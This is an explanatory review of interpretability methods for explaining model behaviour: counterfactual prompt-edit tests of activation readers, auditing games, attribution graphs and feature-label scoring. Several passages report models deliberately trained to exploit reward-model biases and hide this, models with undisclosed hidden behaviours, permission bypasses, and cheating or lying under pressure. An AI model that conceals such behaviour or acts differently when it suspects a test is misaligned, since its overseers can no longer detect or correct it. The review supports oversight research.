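For Gemma, this produced 4,433 claims. The researchers removed claims whose mechanism was vague, whose edit changed several things at once, or whose result did not recur. They also balanced the numbers of true and false claims, which left 1,294.

### The same questions with and without the tools

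The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, received a transcript and one claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the comparison runs, it could also make up to five calls to one tool that read Gemma's activations. It could ask an activation oracle about a stretch of the transcript, get a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of up to 32 tokens per call, or get the 15 most active features of a sparse autoencoder at each of those tokens. It could not edit the prompt or the activations.

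The researchers scored the probabilities by AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. They repeated the test with predictors from two other companies.

| Available to the predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
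| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the two autoencoders made Gemini's predictions much worse. The researchers also varied the number of calls and the number of tokens per call with Opus 4.8. Every resulting change in AUROC was between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95 percent confidence interval included zero.

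The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, both with and without written reasoning, and for the full set of 4,433 claims. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool. This didn't help either, so poor settings are unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

### What the readings left out

In one case, the tools led the predictor to correct its answer. Gemma had explained an odd expression in some code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising it. The expression was really a by-product of a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from machine code. The predictor first assumed that the decompiler's other traces in the prompt had led Gemma to this explanation. But the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation and never decompilers, which suggested a memorised association, so the predictor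 switched to that answer.

In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference, although it had leaned towards the right answer with only the transcript.

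Karvonen and colleagues searched the natural language autoencoder's descriptions for a general reason, using 479 claims whose edit had changed the behaviour. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the cue and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 claims, or 0.6 percent. The share rose to 1.2 percent when the search covered descriptions of every token in the transcript instead of only the tokens the predictor had chosen.

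Weaker hints were more common. A judge that didn't know the labels found at least one supporting hint for 47 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones. The hints alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript alone on the same claims. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by 0.001, so they mostly repeated what was already in the transcript. For the parcel, such descriptions would probably mention hot weather, refrigeration and couriers. The engineer would still have to work out which of these had affected the booking.

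The descriptions also made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that did have an effect and rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that didn't. These changes roughly cancel in the overall score, but an engineer looking for the cause of a departure would dismiss a real cue more often after reading the descriptions.

### Why planted behaviour is easier to find

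Some of the same tools had done well in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and measure whether a tool helps an auditor discover it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues created such a model, which secretly aims for high scores from the automated scorer used in its training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later set auditing agents to work on a variant of it. The model had learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all such scorers, including giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

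An auditor succeeded if it found that the model knew it was exploiting these biases. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read autoencoder descriptions of this as a known bias of scorers. A sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help, because it had features for individual biases but none for the idea that connected them. The language autoencoder's advantage disappeared when the agent could search only the part of the training data containing the invented documents, since a simple search found them almost immediately.

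Another auditing game gives weaker support for reading activations. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't disclose when asked. Their most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under study, which is closer to editing the context than to reading activations. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model.

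Karvonen and colleagues explain that the tools do better with planted quirks because narrow training tends to leave a concept active that appears nowhere in the prompt. If a model has been trained to keep a secret word, an auditor can find the word by reading which concepts are active as the reply begins and picking one that the conversation never mentioned. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so this method can't distinguish it from the prompt's other contents.

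The five lines in the parcel case are like this. A good reading would show all of them, and none would stand out. If the developer had secretly trained the agent to favour one courier company, a recurring description such as "preferred partner" would stand out, because nothing in the context explains it. So a reading is most likely to add to what the transcript shows when training caused the departure, and less likely to when the agent was adapting to its circumstances.

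### Proposing causes and choosing between them

Defenders of these tools often say they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which other methods can then test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that investigators usually start with only a vague idea of what happened and can't think of the right question. They also consider an unprompted description better evidence than an oracle's answer to a leading question.

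Karvonen and colleagues tested how much the tool had contributed to four published discoveries of this kind. They described each behaviour without giving its cause and asked two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, for their five best guesses at the cause, ten times each. Both models' training ended before the discoveries appeared. The table shows how often the guesses included the published cause.

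| Behaviour | Published cause | First guess (4.1, 4.5) | In first three (4.1, 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English message in Russian | Faulty training data with translated prompts and untranslated replies | 9, 3 | 10, 6 |
| Reports the right sum although its tool returned a wrong one | It had already worked out the answer | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | It chose the rhyme before starting the second line | 2, 7 | 8, 10 |
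| Keeps giving a wrong answer that its own working contradicts | It had memorised the problem with a wrong answer | 10, 6 | 10, 10 |

This suggests that good hypotheses are easy to generate and that the harder task is identifying the right one. The researchers expect that a leading model would rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses, but they have not measured this. There were also only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have influenced their wording.

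Guessing from a description works only after someone has noticed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues accept that unusual readings could help pick out transcripts from a large collection. This might help an organisation with thousands of uneventful runs and no obvious reason to examine any of them. Once someone has picked out the express booking, though, the engineer can already get most of the hypotheses from the five lines and needs to choose between them.

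### Cases that no clean edit can settle

CHIVE's answers come from editing the prompt and rerunning the model, and anyone who can do that doesn't need to predict the result. The researchers therefore treat their test as a proxy for cases where nobody can check. In a post accompanying the paper, Karvonen and colleagues cite a safety report on one of Anthropic's models, according to which the model saw its bypass of a permission as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission had it seen this as illegitimate, which the reading doesn't test. They advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive at most, and add that most such reports don't compare the readings with what the transcript alone would have suggested.

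In the forum discussion of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a co-author who appears to be Samuel Marks calls the test fair and says the result lowered his opinion of the tools. But he had expected them to be most useful elsewhere, for example in finding out whether a model avoided serious harm only because it suspected a test. Realistic scenarios in which a model could do serious harm are very hard to write, so edits may not be able to settle that question. A reader in the same discussion suggests that the result may instead reflect that many of the behaviours are habits picked up from training data, with little processing for a tool to detect.

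CHIVE did find such behaviours. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14, Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a hit. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen3-8B picked it in only 4 of 30 runs. Most of the behaviours were about this simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. Karvonen and colleagues say that more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer internal representations, but that a failure on simple behaviour is not an encouraging sign for harder cases.

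The rules of the test exclude steering and activation patching, because both come close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictor is supposed to predict. The result therefore isn't evidence against the interventions that showed a model's interpretation of its situation affecting what it did. The researchers also didn't test linear probes or circuit-tracing tools. They think activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case a tool would need access to the model's weights or circuits. Alternatively, the information may be there but current tools fail to extract it. No one knows how high a perfect tool could score, since some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without running them.

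### Better descriptions and trained observers

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, later tried to improve the tools by giving the autoencoder activations from several layers and from earlier tokens, and by briefly training it to avoid false statements. This improved most of their test results, but not those for the question closest to CHIVE's. In that test, Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If Qwen chose that option, a judge had to tell from the autoencoder's description whether Qwen would have answered correctly without the square.

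Longer training didn't help with this question either. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, in the parcel case, a better autoencoder could better explain how the agent interpreted the repair note, but might still not show whether the discount changed the booking.

They also found a case where descriptions did add to the text. Qwen3-8B judged the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the documents, for almost every wording of the question. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. How much an internal reading adds therefore depends partly on how well the reader can interpret the transcript alone, and CHIVE's predictors were very strong readers.

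Other researchers question whether training for reconstruction can make descriptions accurate. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which descriptions with one falsified claim picked out the right activation from 40 94.9 percent of the time, compared with 95.0 percent for the originals. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the standard training makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds unsupported details. A different training signal kept the benefit and added such details more slowly.

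Another approach is to train the model to answer questions about itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of CHIVE's claims, and it became roughly as good as Opus 4.8 at predicting how edits would change Qwen's behaviour. Qwen apparently had no special access to its own workings, because a Llama model trained on the same kind of data about Qwen did just as well. Training models to write full explanations instead had mixed results. The explanations were confident, specific and often wrong, and they made strong predictors less accurate.

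*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It gives Qwen3.6-27B a separate observer role, which shares the model's weights and activations and answers questions about its behaviour. One stage of the observer's training uses questions made with CHIVE's method. On tests for behaviour such as flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks, the observer reached a mean AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside model reading the transcript and 0.796 for an activation oracle.

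Two larger models trained on the same data reached only 0.684 and 0.647, and the paper presents this as evidence that the observer benefits from access to the model's internals. But both scored well below the outside model that had no such training, so they may have been poor at the task. When the observer reasoned before answering, its advantage over the outside model largely disappeared. The tests also mostly measure whether the model misbehaved, but a manager asking about the express booking already knows what the agent did.

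## Tracing the circuit behind an action

Karvonen and colleagues found that descriptions of activations almost never stated that a cue had caused the behaviour. They didn't test circuit tracing, which is designed to find such causal links. Circuit tracing follows the computation from the words of a single prompt, through intermediate concepts, to one token of the output. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output.

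Researchers at Anthropic published the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) explains how to make the graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model.

One example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would probably work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence in training.

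### From a prompt to a graph

Besides attention, which moves information between tokens, each layer of a language model has a block called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes the information at each token. Because single units in an MLP respond to unrelated kinds of content, the researchers train a more readable substitute for all the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder imitates what the MLP computes from it:

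a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

Here x_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists how active each of that layer's features is, and ŷ_ℓ is the estimate of the MLP's output. E and D are matrices learned in training. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones, which shortens the chains people have to follow. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

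In a smaller test model with 18 layers, the substitute predicted the same next token as the original model on only 50 percent of a set of moderately difficult prompts. The researchers therefore build a corrected version for each prompt they study. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, and fix the attention weights at their values in the original model. The corrected version always gives the same output as the original model, but nobody can interpret the error terms.

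With attention fixed, the direct influence of a feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activity of s, and w is how much one unit of that activity adds to the input of t on this prompt. The influences on t add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the software prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the influences, rescales each node's inputs to add up to 1, and sums over paths of every length:

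B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A is now the matrix of rescaled influences, I is the identity matrix, and B measures how much each node influences every other node, directly or indirectly. The software removes nodes and connections with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent.

Researchers then inspect the remaining features and group those that play the same role. For the Dallas prompt, they grouped several features about different aspects of Texas, such as its law and government, as "Texas". Another feature was active on text about landmarks in central Texas, but its main effect here was to promote the word "Austin", so they put it in a group called "say Austin".

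In the finished graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", which suggests that the model uses two-step reasoning and a memorised shortcut at the same time.

### Confirming it in the original model

Because the graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers changed groups of features in the original model and measured the effect on its answer. Before any change, "Austin" had a probability of 98 percent. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" group became less active and the most likely answers became two other state capitals, Albany and Sacramento.

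They also suppressed the "Texas" features and activated features taken from prompts about other places. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports these results:

| Features put in place of "Texas" | Strength | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

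This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised sentence about Dallas could not produce Constantinople. The last three swaps needed much stronger activation, possibly because those places are not American states and fit this circuit less well.

Part of the confirmation is automatic, though, because the software holds the changed features fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer have to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence. They also settled their groups and labels before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the diagram to fit the results.

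Ameisen and colleagues tested the links more systematically. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same changes to the original model and the corrected substitute, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers. A short link in a graph is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain.

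### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and call them a biased sample. An engineer who has to explain a particular booking can't move on to another prompt when the graph is unreadable, as researchers studying a model in general can.

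Error terms are one cause of failure. In an example graph from the 18-layer model, only 61 percent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. In another case, a user asked Haiku in scrambled spelling for malicious software, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal.

The graphs also don't explain attention. When asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly answered "B". The graph showed that it had taken the letter from the option containing 1945, but not how it had identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

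*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists answers copied from earlier in the prompt among the method's failures, because the graph just connects the earlier word to the output. This could mislead someone investigating the parcel, since the word "express" appears in the line about the discount. If the agent copied the word from there, the graph could show a strong connection between the discount and the booking even if the agent had chosen express because of the heat.

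Length is another obstacle. The researchers had not scaled the method beyond prompts of about 100 tokens. With 235 active features per token, a prompt of that length has about 23,500 active features before pruning. At the same rate, an agent task of 12,400 tokens, the average in the GAIA2 benchmark, would have about 2.9 million. Each graph also explains only one output token, so if the agent writes "avoid the depot tonight" before it names a carrier, the engineer would need more graphs to explain those words.

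Reading a graph is also slow. It could take one of the researchers over an hour, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a few hours of work for prompts of only tens of words.

The graph may also fail to explain why the agent didn't do something, such as use the standard carrier. It normally includes only active features, but the answer may depend on a suppressed one. The researchers ran into this problem when they asked Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays. Haiku has features that make it decline to answer by default, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. The researchers found these features only by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

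### Open tools and automatic grouping

Two months after the papers, Anthropic released free software for the method (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The library, *circuit-tracer*, makes graphs for open models, displays them in a browser, and lets users change features to test what the graphs show. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from five organisations, reports that several groups have built their own versions and reproduced many of the original findings. For example, the small open model Gemma-2-2B also gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas, while using shortcuts as well. By the time of the review, users of the public website Neuronpedia had made more than 7,000 graphs.

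The review also mentions an extension that accounts for attention, but nobody had yet reproduced it on open models. The extension would address one of the most important gaps for agents, because much of an agent's work is picking the relevant item from a long context. More recent projects include *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which makes graphs for a model that also takes images. In the latter, human experts still work out the final circuit.

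Researchers have made more progress on reducing the time people spend grouping features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature using five texts that activate it and the words it promotes or suppresses. The model then sorts the 50 most influential features into groups, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or removes groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

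The test of the method used 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with an American state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The software found a group of features for the intermediate step in 97 of them. In two of the other three, it missed relevant features that were in the pruned graph, and in the third, the graph contained none. Suppressing the groups it found made the correct answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, so the groups affected the model's answers.

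But the researchers knew which state or country to look for, whereas nobody knows in advance what the intermediate step should be in the parcel case. The software also doesn't account for how features influence one another or where in the prompt each feature is active. On arithmetic problems, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. Patel and colleagues studied only one small model, and they present the graphs as a source of hypotheses.

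The researchers also searched for interesting graphs without a question in mind. The software labelled graphs for 1,000 short Wikipedia extracts, and another language model rated them. The researchers examined the ten that remained after filtering and found two interesting. In one, the text said that a highway follows "the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Many river-related features were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model's longer continuations named the Flathead River. A search like this could help an organisation find unusual runs among thousands of bookings, if the method worked on contexts as long as an agent's.

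So far the graphs in these studies have mostly explained a single word after a short text. For agent tasks, Tan and colleagues relied mainly on scores for the input tokens, which don't show the intermediate concepts. An engineer who wants an attribution graph of the booking would probably have to shorten the context, then check that the agent still books express about as often as before.

### From mechanism to situation

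A graph describes how information moved through a model on one prompt. A manager who wants to learn from the booking needs a situational explanation, which also covers what would have led the agent to book the standard carrier. One of the Haiku studies shows how much a graph can contribute to such an explanation.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. The model refused, although it would advertise either product alone. In the graph, features about the danger of mixing them activated features for harmful requests, which led the model to refuse. When the researchers suppressed the features about mixing, the model wrote the advertisement. When they suppressed only the features for harmful requests, it wrote a safety warning instead.

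This covers several items on the interview checklist. The cues were the two chemicals, and the graph showed that the model took the combination to mean that someone could be harmed. The researchers identified the conditions by giving the model two other prompts, which showed that either chemical alone would have been acceptable.

Arguably, turning such a graph into a situational explanation only takes more work. Software can group the features, and an engineer can make a second graph for a typical run and look for differences. The researchers already compare prompts this way, pairing Dallas with Oakland and Jordan with Batkin, and Ameisen and colleagues expect comparisons of similar prompts to be important in much future work.

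The following comparison is hypothetical. Suppose the engineer shortens the context to about 100 tokens and has the agent name a carrier without writing any reasoning first. The engineer then makes two graphs, one for the hot evening with the cold store shut and one for the same context with a forecast of 18 °C and the store working. Both graphs show what contributes to the score of "express" minus the score of "standard", so they include the foil. The table gives the direct contributions to this difference at a sampling temperature of 1.

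| Group of features | 18 °C, store working | 34 °C, store shut | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine at risk | +0.2 | +3.4 | +3.2 |
| Trouble at the depot | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Discount | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Complaint | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Usual carrier | −2.3 | −2.1 | +0.2 |
| Error terms | −0.2 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| Total | −1.9 | +3.3 | +5.2 |

Considering only the two carriers, the totals correspond to an express booking in 13 percent of runs on the mild evening and 96 percent on the hot one. Features for a risk to the medicine account for most of the change, and features for trouble at the depot account for a smaller part. On the question the edits left open, this would suggest that the agent booked express mainly because it treated the medicine as at risk, and only to a small extent to avoid a depot with a problem.

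The discount slightly favours express in both runs, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. About a fifth of the change comes from error terms and is unexplained. The comparison is also simple because only two lines of the context differ. If the engineer used a real booking from another day, the addresses, dates and wording would differ too, and many of the differences between the graphs would be unrelated to the choice of carrier.

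### What one graph leaves undetermined

Even a perfectly labelled graph of the hot evening might not show whether the agent needed both cues. Suppose a feature for risk to the medicine receives an input of 3 from the forecast and 3 from the repair note, for a total of 6. Either cue alone would activate the feature if its threshold were 2, but both would be necessary if it were 5. The graph would look the same either way, because the feature would have the same activity and the same two inputs.

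The engineer can solve this particular problem by looking up the threshold in the transcoder and making graphs for the other two combinations of weather and cold store. But a single graph is reliable only for prompts similar to the one it describes. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected substitute to a mathematical approximation that matches a curve around one point and diverges further away. A graph made at 34 °C may therefore be a poor guide to what the agent would do at 28 °C.

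A more fundamental objection is that different circuits can produce the same behaviour. In one circuit, the forecast and the repair note both feed a single judgement that the medicine is at risk, which leads the agent to book express. In another, the forecast activates features for hot weather and the repair note activates features for avoiding the depot. Each favours express separately, and the agent never combines them into a judgement about the medicine. Both circuits can produce the same booking rates in all four situations, so rerunning those situations cannot distinguish them, however many times it is done.

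Intervening on the features can help narrow down the possible circuits. In the invented steering results given earlier, subtracting the risk direction removed most of the express bookings, which favours the circuit with a single judgement. But each intervention rules out only circuits that would have produced a different result, and others will usually remain.

The substitute model adds to this uncertainty, because training it to match the original model's outputs doesn't guarantee that it computes them in the same way. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a cross-layer transcoder and separate transcoders for each layer gave different graphs of the same model. The separate transcoders showed a seven-step path through features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. The cross-layer transcoder also hid a loop that the original model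 may use, in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other.

*The Circuits Research Landscape* gives another example involving addition. Researchers have evidence that models represent numbers on a spiral and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs show something like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of digits. The transcoder used to build the graphs may have broken a smooth structure into pieces, since its training rewards keeping the information but not the geometry.

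Tests of a circuit also depend on how the researcher switches a feature off. In the hypothetical graph for the hot evening, the risk features contribute 3.4 to a total of 3.3. Suppose that they would contribute 0.9 on an average past booking, and that nothing else changes when the engineer intervenes.

| Change to the risk features | Score difference | Express rather than standard |
|---|---|---|
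| None | +3.3 | 96% |
| Set to their average over past bookings | +0.8 | 69% |
| Set to zero | −0.1 | 48% |
| Set to the opposite of their value | −3.5 | 3% |

An engineer who replaced the features with their average would conclude that they mattered moderately, while one who reversed them would conclude that they controlled the booking almost completely. Ameisen and colleagues usually reverse features and report the layer at which the change has the greatest effect. This is a reasonable check that a connection exists, but it exaggerates how much the model ordinarily depends on it. For the parcel, using the average fits the manager's question better, because it compares the hot evening with an ordinary booking.

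How much these objections matter depends on how detailed the explanation has to be. A manager doesn't need to know whether the model took two steps or seven to get from the repair note to the risk. If different transcoders and different ways of intervening all show that the agent treated the medicine as at risk, the manager can rely on that broad conclusion without knowing the exact circuit. If the conclusion changes with the transcoder, spending more time labelling the graph won't help.

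An engineer can use edits and reruns to find which conditions would have changed the booking without knowing the circuit, so it makes sense to do them first. A graph is worth the extra work mainly when two interpretations predict the same bookings in every situation the engineer can construct, and the organisation would write a different rule for each.

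## Matching feature labels to practitioners' concepts

In the hypothetical comparison of two graphs, features labeled "medicine at risk" accounted for most of the change. A manager will assume that the label means what a dispatcher would mean by it. If the features respond to any mention of medicine in summer, the manager could draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate graph.

### How automatic labels are made and scored

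*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual method for writing and scoring labels. GPT-4 read texts that activated one neuron (a single unit) of GPT-2 XL and wrote a label for it. It then used only the label to predict the neuron's activity on each token of test texts. The label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of labels scored poorly.

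Even the highest-scoring labels were unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used new sentences to test 300 labels that had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron fired on 64 percent of the words and phrases that fitted its label, and only half of those it fired on fitted the label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but missed a "Thursday". Using activation patching, the researchers also found no evidence that the neurons passed the labelled concepts on to the model's answers.

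Labels for sparse autoencoder features score higher than labels for neurons. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature fired. A language model read 40 short excerpts with the active tokens marked and wrote a label. A scoring model then used the label in two tests. In detection, it read whole excerpts and predicted which ones the feature fired on. In fuzzing, it read excerpts with some tokens marked and predicted whether the feature fired on those tokens. The feature fired on half the excerpts, so guessing scores about 0.5.

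The median label scored 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, compared with 0.51 for labels assigned at random. People also rated how well 81 of the labels described the texts, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the fuzzing scores.

### How a poor label gets a good score

Some labels are true only of a feature's strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest examples were all about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A label written from those examples mentioned physical barriers, chemical reactions and data processing. But the feature also fired on "buff" and on the television character Buffy. When tested on the full range of activations, this label scored 0.74 for detection, while a label written from examples across the range scored 0.93. A test that used only the strongest examples would have hidden the difference.

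Using the full range of examples can also make a label too vague. Another feature's strongest examples were clearly about food, often leftovers, and a label based on them scored 0.89. With weaker examples included, the language model wrote a label about prepositions, articles and words for possession, which scored 0.54.

A more systematic problem is that labels are too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the dataset, the label will probably leave out "Hello" and still get a perfect score. When the researchers compared labels with exact text patterns, about half were nearly perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

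Huang and colleagues explain how the original score can give a wrong label full marks. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The method tests the label on five texts that activate the neuron most strongly and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the random five have about a 0.5 percent chance of including one, so the wrong label almost always gets full marks. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compared 17 ways to score labels on GPT-2 models. Ordinary correlation came first, and correlation on a mixture of top and random texts came 15th.

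An accurate label may also fit many other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels, with 101 features labelled "plural nouns". Some of the experts' notes distinguished between these features, for example by saying that one was active in algebra or in scientific texts, but a list of labels omits these notes. McCann proposes testing whether a reader can use a label to distinguish texts that activate its feature from texts that activate a similar feature. In the parcel example, a label such as "weather" would fail this test if the model had separate features for heat, storms and forecasts.

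The test items can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The software had centered most of the positive excerpts on their strongest activation. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Chen had to reconstruct the marks partly by inference, but a rule that only counted the marks scored 0.969.

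This doesn't show that the language models used the shortcut, and they rarely followed it in the few items where it gave the wrong answer. The labels also contained information about the features. On excerpts cut at random points, one scoring model's predictions correlated with actual activity at 0.331 when it had the right labels and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. A score is therefore more informative alongside the result for shuffled labels.

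Scores for individual features are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeated the process on two models with different random samples of text. On three of four metrics, the ten best-scoring features from different samples overlapped about as much as chance would predict, or less. Average scores varied much less. An engineer who picks the best-labelled feature for heat may therefore be relying partly on luck.

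### Why practitioners' concepts are harder

Feature labels like "plural nouns" describe the text, while practitioners' concepts often describe what a situation means for their work. A nurse who thinks "this handover is going badly" may have noticed a vague answer, a question asked twice and a missing dose, none of which is alarming alone. "Cold chain at risk" can apply to a heatwave, a van door left open or a delay at customs, and texts about these have few words in common.

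Such concepts also depend on local practice. Suppose the standard carrier's Friday collections stay in an unrefrigerated van until Saturday morning. The company's dispatchers would see "Friday, standard carrier" as a risk to medicine, but a model would have no basis for treating it as one unless its context mentioned the van. An autoencoder trained on general text probably won't have a feature for that combination.

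Another difficulty is that ordinary features describe single tokens, while a bad handover is a property of a whole conversation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary attempt to address this by averaging activations over a whole turn before training the autoencoder. In one example, an assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain the digit 9. The strongest ordinary features were about numbers and arithmetic, but the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judged the averaged features the more complete description in 77 percent of comparisons. However, they were worse for identifying a particular turn among ten (74 percent, compared with 95 percent for ordinary features), because averaging loses specific words.

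Even a concept the model does represent may not correspond to a single feature. In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces one general feature with several narrower ones. A "hot weather" feature might split into features for temperature forecasts, heatwaves and summer holidays. An engineer who looks at only one of these will miss part of the concept.

In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some of the texts it should cover. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes how this can happen with a general feature for mathematics and a specific one for algebra. Training penalises the autoencoder for feature activity, so it can learn to activate only the algebra feature on a text about algebra, even though the text is also about mathematics. Similarly, a "hot weather" feature might not fire on "heatwave", and the engineer could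 wrongly conclude that the agent had overlooked the heat.

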